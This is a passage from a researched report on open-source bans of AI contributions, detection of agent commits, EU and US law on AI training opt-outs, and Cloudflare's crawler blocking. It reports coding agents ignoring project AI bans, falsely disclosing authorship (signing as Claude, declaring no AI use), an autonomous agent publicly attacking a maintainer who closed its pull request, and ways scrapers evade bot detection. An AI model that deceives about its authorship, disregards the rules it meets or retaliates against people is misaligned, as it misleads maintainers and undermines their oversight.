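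Many of these contributors had little reason to care about a ban. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that people use AI to make their GitHub profiles look better to recruiters. A stranger who does this loses nothing if one project closes the request. In *doc* (2026), a discussion of an AI policy for Bitcoin's main software, one developer did not oppose adding a policy but doubted that it would stop such people. Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, argues that such policies are meant to shape social norms. If so, a ban should work best on regular contributors, who want the maintainers' respect but probably already caused the least trouble.

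### How well anyone can tell that a contributor broke a ban

Several coding agents, tools that can edit and test software on their own, add a line to each commit (a saved set of changes) naming the tool as co-author. Users can remove this line. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed such labels from 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of which were by agents, and tested whether software could still identify the agents' work.

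The best detector found half of the agents' commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged came from agents. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 would come from agents. The detector would catch 29 of them and wrongly flag about 59 commits by people. The real error rate is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers counted every unlabelled commit as human and some of those were surely written with AI.

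The detectors also relied heavily on length. A typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, while a person's in the same project had 10. Among commits of similar size, the best detector ranked a Claude Code commit above a human one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anyone who wants to hide an agent's work could therefore remove most of the evidence these detectors use by shortening the message.

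The accuracy of maintainers' judgement is harder to measure. In 117 of the cases Raskin and colleagues studied, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked like AI. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that just 4.1% of contributors protested, but someone who submits a patch in passing may not bother to argue. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to a media player, with 8,770 added lines, that the maintainer closed as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines of code. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, and the record does not show who was right. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a ready-made policy that projects can copy, includes an advance apology for mistaken judgements of this kind.

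Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows specific signs that nobody checked a chatbot's output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that do not exist. Under this rule, editors don't have to judge style. It catches careless use but does not affect careful users whose articles have real references.

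Careless use is also becoming rarer. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, writes that slop reports to QEMU have become more plausible and harder to identify. One reporter filed 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes.

How much detection matters depends on why a project bans AI. A maintainer who cares about quality can reject a bad patch without knowing who wrote it. Projects short of reviewing time can ration it. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes contributors sending ten or more pull requests in a day to Apache DataFusion, a database project. The project then limited how many each person could have open.

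The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He classed only about 20% of submissions as AI slop, according to RedMonk, so a rule against slop would have left most of the useless reports in place. Stenberg instead ended the payments in 2026, which reduced the incentive to submit worthless reports, whether or not AI wrote them.

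Maintainers cannot catch copyright violations by judging quality, because a good patch that copies somebody's code without permission looks like any other good patch. The projects with the strongest legal reasons for a ban therefore depend most on contributors telling the truth about whether they used AI.

### What coding agents do with a project's rules

A ban could work without detection if coding agents read the rules and declined the work. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents do this. They took 106 reported problems from 49 projects with written AI rules, gave each agent a copy of the project with its rules, and asked it to fix the problem.

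On their own, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, and none declined to work on a project that bans AI. The researchers then copied the rule word for word into AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents load when they start. In a separate test, when an agent broke a rule, they told it which clause it had violated and asked it to fix its submission.

| Agent and model | Refused banned work, ban quoted | Withdrew banned work when told | Disclosed AI use unaided | Disclosed AI use, rule quoted |
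|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 40% | 76% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 0 of 29 | 2 of 30 | 17% | 60% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 37% | 77% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 0 of 27 | 4 of 27 | 23% | 20% |

The abstract's claim that agents never refused under any condition is slightly too strong given the first two columns. The disclosure results are good evidence of constraint, because the tasks were the same with and without the quoted rule. For three of the four agents, quoting the rule roughly doubled or tripled the rate of disclosure, even though the rule carried no penalty.

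But some of the disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek's model sometimes signed their work as Claude's, and some agents ticked a box declaring that no AI had been used. Yang and colleagues point out that the tool could prevent the false signatures by filling in the model's name automatically.

Training is a likelier explanation for this pattern than the cheap-talk argument, on which developers obey a signal when they lose little by doing so. The pattern does resemble that argument, since adding a line of disclosure is easy and refusing means abandoning the task. But Yang and colleagues suggest that developers reward agents for finishing work and never for stopping, so an agent has not learned to treat "I should not contribute here" as a success. The agent also has a user who asked for the fix, so the project's rule is in much the same position as a robots.txt rule applied to a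 user-triggered fetcher.

The test would fail an agent that wrote the patch but warned its user that the project would not accept it, which is harsh because open-source licences let anyone change their own copy. Such warnings must have been rare in the unaided runs, since the agents hardly ever opened the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. Within the study, greater capability did not help. GPT-5.5 was the most reliable at running a project's required checks, but it was the only model that never withdrew banned work.

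Giving agents a project's ordinary rules also had only a limited effect in one study. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested agents against 823 written policies from 12 projects, and supplying the policies in advance raised compliance by only 8.75% on average.

These results suggest that a new kind of signal, instructions addressed directly to AI agents, may not work well. The llama.cpp project, which develops a program for running AI models on ordinary computers, tells fully autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Enforcing such a rule can also expose a maintainer to attack. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

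### What toolmakers and hosts changed

There is little sign that toolmakers added authorship labels because of maintainers' bans. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text, Cursor lets them switch it off, and Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's label in its Visual Studio Code editor in three consecutive releases. Users control these settings, which do not take the receiving project's policy into account. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that many agents leave no marker.

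Projects also disagree about whether they want the labels. Hora and colleagues found that some require contributors to name the tool, while Requests, a popular Python library, orders them to delete lines crediting AI as a co-author. The Linux kernel recently stopped requiring model names to avoid "free advertising" for software companies. To satisfy every project, a toolmaker would need its agent to read each project's rules, which the agents in Yang and colleagues' test seldom did.

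In 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers limit pull requests to people they have already added to a project (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*) or turn them off altogether (Geerling, *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*). Live in the Future reports that a GitHub product manager had opened a discussion of low-quality contributions in January. This suggests GitHub was responding to the volume of bad submissions, which troubles projects with and without bans, so the new settings are weak evidence that the bans had any influence.

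GitHub makes Copilot, so it could have made a leading coding agent respect bans. Instead, it gave maintainers a way to block contributions from agents and people alike, and projects that use it lose newcomers who might have become maintainers. Codeberg, a smaller host, changed its terms of service to ban AI-generated contributions across its whole site, as Raskin and colleagues note. Like individual projects, though, it has trouble telling who broke the rule.

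AI coding tools have improved because the models got better, not because projects banned AI contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), the maintainer of a terminal program estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he receives. He writes that AI fixes used to be wrong or lazy but are now mostly in the right area.

Several projects have relaxed their rules as the tools improved. In *docs/devel* (Bonzini, 2026), a QEMU developer proposed in May 2026 to allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Bonzini argued that projects which accept AI code had so far met no serious legal trouble, and that mistakes in these areas would be easy to undo. His proposal also let maintainers approve larger AI contributions. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that exception. He reasoned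 that a rule meant to limit the damage from copied code should apply to the whole project, whereas a maintainer can sensibly waive a rule that exists only to save his own time. Libreboot, which replaces the software that starts a computer, dropped its total ban in November 2026 for a policy of reducing AI code, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

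Other projects have tightened their rules. Hora and colleagues quote a rule from the search engine Meilisearch that asked contributors to disclose AI use. By 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a catalogue of bans, listed Meilisearch as refusing AI-generated content in all outside contributions, including comments.

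## Laws and court rulings that give an opt-out force

Maintainers who ban AI-written code have no legal backing, but when a newspaper in the European Union refuses training crawlers, EU copyright law gives that refusal legal effect. The United States has no equivalent rule, so publishers there have tried to enforce robots.txt through laws made for other purposes.

### How a refusal takes effect in EU law

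Suppose the imaginary magazine that disallows GPTBot is published in Antwerp and owns the rights to its articles. A crawler that loads an article makes a copy of it, and under EU law copying needs the rightholder's permission unless an exception applies. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. If the magazine had not opted out, OpenAI could probably rely on this exception to copy its articles for training.

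Article 4(3) removes the exception when the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for material online. The magazine's Disallow line does this. OpenAI then needs permission again, and the magazine can sue for infringement in a national court if OpenAI copies the articles without it.

The permission argument against no-AI licences therefore fails here, because under Article 4(3) the refusal is what makes permission necessary.

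Rightholders cannot opt out of the directive's separate exception for scientific research, in Article 3. The right to opt out of other mining belongs to the rightholder, who often does not control robots.txt. The directive allows that mining unless the rightholder objects, so the right does not protect the artists who had never heard of robots.txt.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

EU copyright law mainly governs copying inside the EU, so a copyright suit is a weak remedy against a developer that copies European articles onto servers in Virginia. The AI Act avoids this problem by imposing a duty on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting reservations of rights. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training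 took place.

The duty has covered new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Nobody could fine a company for a breach in the first year, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

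These powers are of limited use to a single publisher, because the preamble says that the Commission should check whether a developer has met its obligations without assessing the training data work by work. If a crawler ignores a publisher's robots.txt file, the publisher still has to go to court.

Developers can show that they meet the duty by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as RFC 9309 describes it, and to respect other widely adopted machine-readable signals. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, writes that most of the largest American and European model companies signed. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the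 chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds both companies.

The Code's commitment on robots.txt covers crawlers that a company runs or has run on its behalf, so it gives little protection to the 1,583 sites that Cui and colleagues found blocking GPTBot but admitting Common Crawl's CCBot. The Act's wording is broader because it refers to identifying reservations, not to crawling. But no court has said whether a developer must check the pages in a downloaded archive against their owners' current opt-outs, as Fan and colleagues did.

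Owners also need a way to find out whether a developer respected their refusal. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for it covers the largest web domains they scraped, roughly the top tenth by volume. That list might include a national newspaper but almost certainly not a small Hungarian blog. It also doesn't show whether a developer collected the pages before or after the owner objected.

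### What counts as machine-readable

Robots.txt is the easy case because it is written for software. Courts have disagreed about refusals in ordinary language, such as website terms that forbid scraping.

The leading case concerns LAION, the German nonprofit whose image collection Stability AI used. In 2021, LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website so that a trained model could check whether the caption matched the picture. The agency's terms forbade visitors from using automated programs on the site. Kneschke sued, arguing that this ban was a valid reservation of rights and that it counted as his because the agency sold the photograph for him.

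In 2024, Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but suggested that the agency's terms might well be machine-readable, since language models can process ordinary text. On 10 December 2025, Hamburg's appeal court also ruled for LAION but rejected that suggestion. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the appeal court held that software must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to exclude the work automatically. It judged this by the technology available when LAION copied the photograph in the second half of 2021, before capable language models were in wide use. The terms also did not mention text and data mining, so software would have had to work out whether they covered it.

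According to heise online's *AI Training*, the court ruled that whoever mines the data must prove they complied with a valid reservation, while the rightholder must supply the reservation in machine-readable form. This helps publishers, who can rarely inspect a developer's data. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

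The appeal court objected to the form of the notice, so its ruling gives little guidance on refusals that an intermediary sets for people who never asked for them, such as Shoptet's default line. Kneschke, by contrast, chose to sell through the agency and wanted to rely on its terms.

Other courts and advisers have taken different positions:

| Decision | Refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg regional court, September 2024 | Ordinary-language terms on the agency's site | Probably machine-readable |
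| Amsterdam district court, late 2024 | Publishers' robots.txt rules naming certain AI crawlers | Automated systems must be able to detect and process a refusal; these rules did not cover the defendant |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | Ban on scraping in a data policy on a public web page | Valid |
| Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | The same terms as in 2024 | Not machine-readable in 2021 |
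| Adviser to the EU Court of Justice, November 2026 | General guidance | Robots.txt is valid; ordinary terms may be |

In the Amsterdam case, DPG Media and other publishers sued HowardsHome, a media-monitoring service. Neither that case nor the Danish one was about AI training, but the Amsterdam ruling shows that an owner who refuses crawlers by name in robots.txt has not necessarily reserved any rights against a company that the file leaves out.

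The Hamburg appeal court's test depends on what software can understand, so it may help rightholders more over time. AI developers are badly placed to argue that software cannot read a paragraph of English. Reading sites' terms would also cost them little. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per site, the terms of all 3.4 million sites in Lawenda's survey would total 17 billion tokens, which would cost $1,700 at an assumed price of ten cents per million.

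The better objection is that ordinary language is vague. A ban on "commercial use" might or might not cover training, and a developer that guesses wrong would either infringe copyright or leave out pages whose owners did not mind training. Robots.txt is less vague, which is a good reason to prefer it where the owner can edit the file.

The courts' decisions would affect few sites either way. Lawenda estimated that the share of reachable sites with an opt-out in their terms pages ranges from 0.005% in Slovakia to 0.092% in Poland. In Germany, where two thirds of sites link to such a page, counting refusals found only in the terms would add about 5% to the number of opt-outs. But a stock agency is one site with millions of photographs, so counting sites understates how many works these notices cover.

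### The research exception and memorised lyrics

The Hamburg appeal court also held that LAION could rely on the research exception, from which Kneschke could not have opted out in any format. This second ground may matter more to developers than the first. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the exception applied even though commercial companies might train on the collection, because they had no decisive influence over LAION. A nonprofit can therefore lawfully build a dataset from works whose owners opted out, and a company can then use that dataset.

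The exception that covers LAION does not extend to a company that uses its dataset. LAION distributes only links and captions, so a developer has to download the pictures itself, and that copying falls under Article 4, where refusals count. Even so, a developer that starts from a finished list of links is one step further from the site where the photographer's refusal appears.

In November 2025 a Munich court gave songwriters protection that didn't depend on opting out. It ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German music rights society, over song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court treated preparing training material, training the model and using it later as separate steps. The exception for text and data mining can cover the preparation, but the court held that lyrics retained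 in the model are a copy that serves no mining purpose. It also held OpenAI liable for lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The case has gone to appeal. If the ruling stands, a rightholder who never wrote a robots.txt file could still sue over memorised text, though models memorise much less of most works than of a popular song.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation binds courts in every member state, has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher with a news site about Lake Balaton, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Its main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and its critics, neither of which the article mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in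 2 ways*).

A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's advocates general, proposed answers. An advocate general is an independent adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow it. The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for the judgment.

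Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He still gave his view that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works, according to the Court's press release, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his remarks on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

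Szpunar attached two conditions, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers must have lawful access, so they cannot use obvious pirate sites or get around technical protections. They must also respect refusals. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, and specifically Google-Extended, as a way to refuse. Even a refusal in a site's terms could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. Accepting Google-Extended would give it legal backing, although no site owner can check whether developers obey it. Szpunar's answer is the AI Act's summary of training data, which is too coarse to help most owners.

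Szpunar proposes different rules for chatbot answers. EU law gives press publishers a right over the online use of their articles, which protects the wording but not the facts. He thinks a chatbot that retrieves an article can infringe this right if it gets the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, or if its answer recognisably reuses the article's wording to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. The dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe in the second way, since much of it was invented.

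A publisher that does not opt out has therefore given permission for training, but not for reuse of its articles in chatbot answers. Google argued that publishers who put articles online for free had implicitly agreed to that reuse, and Szpunar rejected the argument. But an assistant that loads a page disallowed in robots.txt would not clearly break his rule. The file keeps out only programs that are built to obey it, so it is doubtful that ignoring it amounts to evading an effective technical measure.

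Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, something no competition authority has found to be true. The objection is especially strong in Google's case. Britain's regulator had to order the company to let publishers opt out of its AI features without leaving search, and almost none of the publishers Meng Liu studied then opted out. A legal right to refuse is less useful to a publisher that cannot afford to use it.

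The Court's answer could also affect search engines. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* reports that the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining. If that is right, a publisher that reserves all mining rights in a general notice might also refuse permission to the search engines that send it readers. Signals that refuse only a named use, such as "ai-train=no", avoid this problem.

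### Is robots.txt a lock?

US law has no equivalent of Article 4(3), so Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and IGN, brought a claim against OpenAI under section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That section forbids anyone to circumvent "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis said that its robots.txt files were such a measure and that GPTBot had circumvented them. The theory was attractive because a publisher that proved circumvention might not also have to defeat a fair use defence.

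On 15 December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor ordinarily has to apply some information or process, with the owner's authority, to gain access. A password meets that definition, but robots.txt does not, because the server still sends its pages to any program that requests them.

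Before the court dismissed its claim, Ziff Davis had asked to add more allegations. It alleged that reputable companies build crawlers that obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had publicly encouraged site owners to rely on the file. It also alleged that OpenAI employees found that obeying the file hindered their work, and that the company then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused the request three days after dismissing the claim. He reasoned that even if all of this were true, the file would stop a crawler only if the crawler's maker had chosen to obey it.

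Nobody had to test these allegations to answer the legal question, and they come from a party to the case. If Ziff Davis proved them, they would be the best evidence so far for the cheap-talk argument, because they would show that OpenAI obeyed refusals only until obeying became inconvenient. GPTBot's compliance on Liu and colleagues' two test sites is weak evidence against the allegations, because those sites held almost no content, while Ziff Davis publishes a large body of professional journalism.

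Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Stein also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim of unjust enrichment (that OpenAI had profited unfairly at the publisher's expense) because federal copyright law overrides it. Ziff Davis can still pursue OpenAI for copyright infringement.

*Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's internet law blog, argues that the ruling leaves the most important questions open because it interprets only one statute. A site could also sue for trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here a server) or under the federal law against computer fraud. In a 2021 case on that law, the Supreme Court suggested that access might depend on whether a technological gate is up or down. A scraper would certainly quote Stein's lawn analogy to argue that robots.txt is not a gate. There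 is little other case law; a search of a large legal database found only 17 cases that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion.

### Reddit's suits

Reddit sells AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, access to its users' posts. It has sued companies that did not pay, on legal theories that depend much less on robots.txt than Ziff Davis's did.

In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California court, mainly for breach of its user agreement, trespass to chattels, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited its servers more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from the site. Anthropic disputed the claims. Like other websites that have tried to enforce their terms of service, Reddit has to show that the crawler's operator accepted them. It also doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, which helped defeat X's original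 complaint against Bright Data.

Reddit's second suit, filed in New York in October 2025, was against Perplexity and three data sellers, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It accused the sellers of taking Reddit's posts from Google's search results by evading Google's system for blocking bots. Reddit said it had published a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that Perplexity could repeat it within hours. Cloudflare's test of Perplexity was similar, except that here the copy came through Google.

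Reddit relied on the same section of the law as Ziff Davis, but pointed to a barrier that actually blocks visitors. That answers Stein's objection to robots.txt but raises another problem, because the law protects measures that operate with the copyright owner's authority. Google runs this barrier for its own reasons, and Reddit's users own the posts.

In these American claims, robots.txt can do the following:

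| Claim | What the site has to prove | How robots.txt helps |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | The crawler got past a measure that controls access | Not at all, on Stein's reading |
| Breach of contract | The operator accepted the site's terms | Little, because reading a file is not agreeing to it |
| Trespass to chattels | The visits were unauthorised and, usually, did harm | As evidence that the visits were unwelcome |
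| Unjust enrichment | The developer profited unfairly | Not at all where copyright law overrides the claim |
| Copyright infringement | The developer copied without permission and without fair use | Perhaps as evidence of bad faith |

A trespass claim would suit the museums and libraries in the Engelberg Center's survey, whose collections were knocked offline by heavy bot traffic. They can prove harm but often cannot tell whom to sue.

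### Whether the law changed what developers do

Researchers could test whether EU law affects crawlers by publishing identical sites with identical refusals in Europe and the United States and recording which crawlers obeyed. Nobody seems to have done this for training crawlers, and the experiment might find no difference between the sites even if the law worked. OpenAI and Google describe the same rules for their training crawlers everywhere, and a developer typically sells one model worldwide. If it obeys refusals in order to sell in Europe, it will also obey them on American sites.

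TollBit found that bots ignore the rules of European sites more often than those of North American sites, which points in the opposite direction. But its figures combine fetchers with training crawlers, and the European duty to respect refusals is clearest for training.

Liu and colleagues finished monitoring their test sites in March 2025, five months before the AI Act's duty began, and the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Common Crawl and Meta already obeyed robots.txt. OpenAI and Google had let owners refuse training by name since 2023. The Act therefore did not create this conduct, though it may help to keep it in place. Companies may still have acted out of fear of European law, since the 2019 directive was already in force and they could see the Act coming. Signing the Code also doesn't show which companies comply, since Meta's crawler obeyed robots.txt on the test sites and Meta then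 declined to sign.

In December 2025, after signing the Code, OpenAI withdrew its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt but kept the promise for GPTBot. This closely fits the law, since the Code covers crawling for training and the rules for fetching pages to answer a question were unsettled. But Anthropic signed the same Code and still promises that its fetcher will obey robots.txt. The cheap-talk argument predicts OpenAI's choice equally well.

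The clearest difference between jurisdictions concerns AI answers. Meng Liu records that for nearly eleven weeks in the summer of 2026, Google honoured its new opt-out only for some site owners in Britain, where a regulator had ordered it to. Google then extended the setting to the rest of the world.

European law may also have had an effect through technical standards. Cooper writes that the drafting of the Code helped prompt the Internet Engineering Task Force to start work on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI. Site owners can use such a vocabulary whatever the law in their country.

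It is harder to establish whether the law keeps opted-out pages out of models, because developers don't publish what they train on. The best available test would compare developers that sell in the EU with those that don't, using pages that first appeared after August 2025 on sites that also refuse Common Crawl. If only the models from developers that don't sell in the EU reproduced those pages, the law would be a plausible reason.

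## Blocking crawlers at the network

A site owner can block a crawler without relying on its operator or a court. Web servers answer each request separately, so the server, or a delivery network in front of it such as Cloudflare, can inspect each request and refuse to send the page. A blocked crawler does not get the page, whether or not its operator honors robots.txt, unless the operator disguises the crawler and tries again.

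### How a network recognises a bot

Networks rely on four main clues, and a determined scraper has a way round each of them:

| Clue | What the network checks | How a bot gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Whether the user agent is on a list | It gives another name, such as Chrome's |
| Address | Whether the request comes from the range that the operator published | It sends requests through other people's home connections |
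| Signature | Whether the request carries a cryptographic signature that only the operator can produce | It leaves requests unsigned, like an ordinary browser |
| Behaviour | Whether the visitor loads pages faster or more regularly than a person would, or fails to run a page's scripts | It slows down and drives a real browser |

The first three methods work best together and mostly on honest bots. For example, if a request names GPTBot but comes from outside OpenAI's published addresses, the network can treat it as an impostor. Only behaviour can expose a bot that hides its identity, but judging by behaviour can lead the network to miss scrapers or to mistake people for them, such as a person who has switched scripts off.

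After recognising a bot, the network can refuse it with an error code or challenge it with a test that ordinary browsers pass without the user noticing. It can also mislead the bot, as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, introduced in March 2025, does by leading suspected scrapers into a maze of machine-written pages. The advantage is that the operator may not learn that its bot was detected. Finally, the network can charge for access. Web standards have long reserved the code 402, "Payment Required", for this purpose.

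A site owner who blocks crawlers and also uses robots.txt should still let them read that file, because a crawler may treat a refused request for it as permission to crawl the site.

Blocking also makes the dispute over user-triggered fetchers less important. OpenAI can argue that robots.txt does not cover ChatGPT-User, but a firewall rule can block that user agent regardless.

### Cloudflare's defaults, 2024 to 2026

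Cloudflare has offered its customers a one-click block on AI crawlers since July 2024, according to The Decoder. At first, crawlers were allowed unless the site's owner blocked them. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began asking the owner of each new domain whether to allow them. Columbia Journalism Review describes this as a shift to a default under which owners must actively allow crawlers. The publishers Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) and the owner of *USA Today* endorsed the change in Cloudflare's announcement.

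Cloudflare also began testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site set a flat price per request. A crawler that agrees to pay receives the page, and one that doesn't receives the 402 code. AI companies reuse stored pages, so a site could earn one fee for a page that serves a thousand people. Payment per answer would fix this, but the site can't count answers and would have to trust the AI company's records. Microsoft already pays some publishers by use. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that Cloudflare released a new version of Pay Per Crawl in July 2026.

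The July 2026 changes also replaced the single block with three categories, which Lee and Becker call Search, Agent and Training in the company's announcement, *Your site, your rules*. Search and Training correspond to search crawlers and training crawlers, and Agent covers both user-triggered fetchers and assistants that operate a browser.

For each category of bot, an owner can allow the bots, block them everywhere or block them only on pages with advertisements. From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare planned to block Training and Agent bots, but not Search bots, by default on pages with advertisements for all new domains. Engadget reported that free accounts would get the same settings unless they opted out. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. That makes sense for a newspaper, but an illustrator's portfolio usually carries no advertisements,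 so this default would leave it open to Training and Agent bots.

The most ambitious part of the plan covered crawlers that collect pages for search and training in one pass. Cloudflare announced that it would hold these crawlers to the strictest rule that applied to them. Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot would then have lost access to every site that blocked training, including sites whose owners had only ever clicked the old one-click button. The plan gave companies a reason to run a separate crawler for each purpose, as Lee and Becker urged.

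### Whether any operator split its crawler

Cloudflare changed this part of the plan on the day it was due to take effect. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that sites could now refuse training while mixed crawlers kept their access for search. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the new controls and an "Accountable" designation as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

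These companies can therefore once again choose whether to honour an opt-out from training. Southern reported that Google and Apple honour it and that support in robots.txt for Bing was still pending. Google seems to have given up little, because it had let owners refuse training through Google-Extended since 2023. Microsoft may have given up more. If it adds the control to Bing, that would be the best example so far of an operator changing its rules after a network threatened to block it.

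The threat was weak because Cloudflare's own customers would have suffered first, by dropping out of Google's results. In August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) described one anecdotal complaint of this kind.

There is no sign in the traffic data that companies split their crawlers. Mixed crawlers made 36.6% of AI-related requests in the Cloudflare data that *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reproduced at the time of the July announcement, and 39.2% in SEOmator's October figures. These shares also depend on how active other crawlers were, but they should have fallen sharply if Google had moved its training to a separate crawler. OpenAI already ran separate crawlers, and in October it promised to honour a shared training signal, which OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls a voluntary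 effort.

Cloudflare can penalize smaller operators. It keeps a list of "Verified" bots and by default blocks bots that are not on it. Since July 2026, the robots.txt files that Cloudflare manages for customers have also included the signal "use=reference", a request that bots index, quote and link to a page but not reproduce it. Lee and Becker write that a bot caught abusing these signals will lose its Verified status, and with it access to many of the sites that use Cloudflare. An otherwise unenforced signal would then be backed by a private penalty. But Cloudflare can see only requests for pages, so to catch an operator that reproduces them it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the operator's own chatbot.

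### Publishers that signal and publishers that block

Large publishers have started to refuse every bot they have not approved. They do this in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both are called blocking.

*The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes the *Journal*, used robots.txt to disallow all bots on its consumer news sites except those on an allowlist. The *Journal*'s list has more than 60 names, including search engines and three OpenAI bots. An allowlist in robots.txt also covers crawlers that the site owner has never heard of, but crawlers can ignore it. A Dow Jones executive told Deck that the new rules signal to other companies "that they must negotiate and partner directly with us".

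Deck cites an analysis by Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, which found that only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallow all bots by default. By contrast, an analysis reported by Search Engine Journal found that 79% of top news publishers block at least one training bot.

People Inc., which publishes *People* and *Food & Wine*, began blocking AI crawlers at the network through Cloudflare in July 2025 and switched to an allowlist at the start of 2026. According to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, the number of user agents the company blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to more than 30,000. Under an allowlist, every unapproved name counts as blocked, including harmless bots and those that rarely visit, but a scraper that identifies itself as Chrome is not counted. The increase therefore shows how many bots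 a blocklist misses, but does not measure how much scraping stopped.

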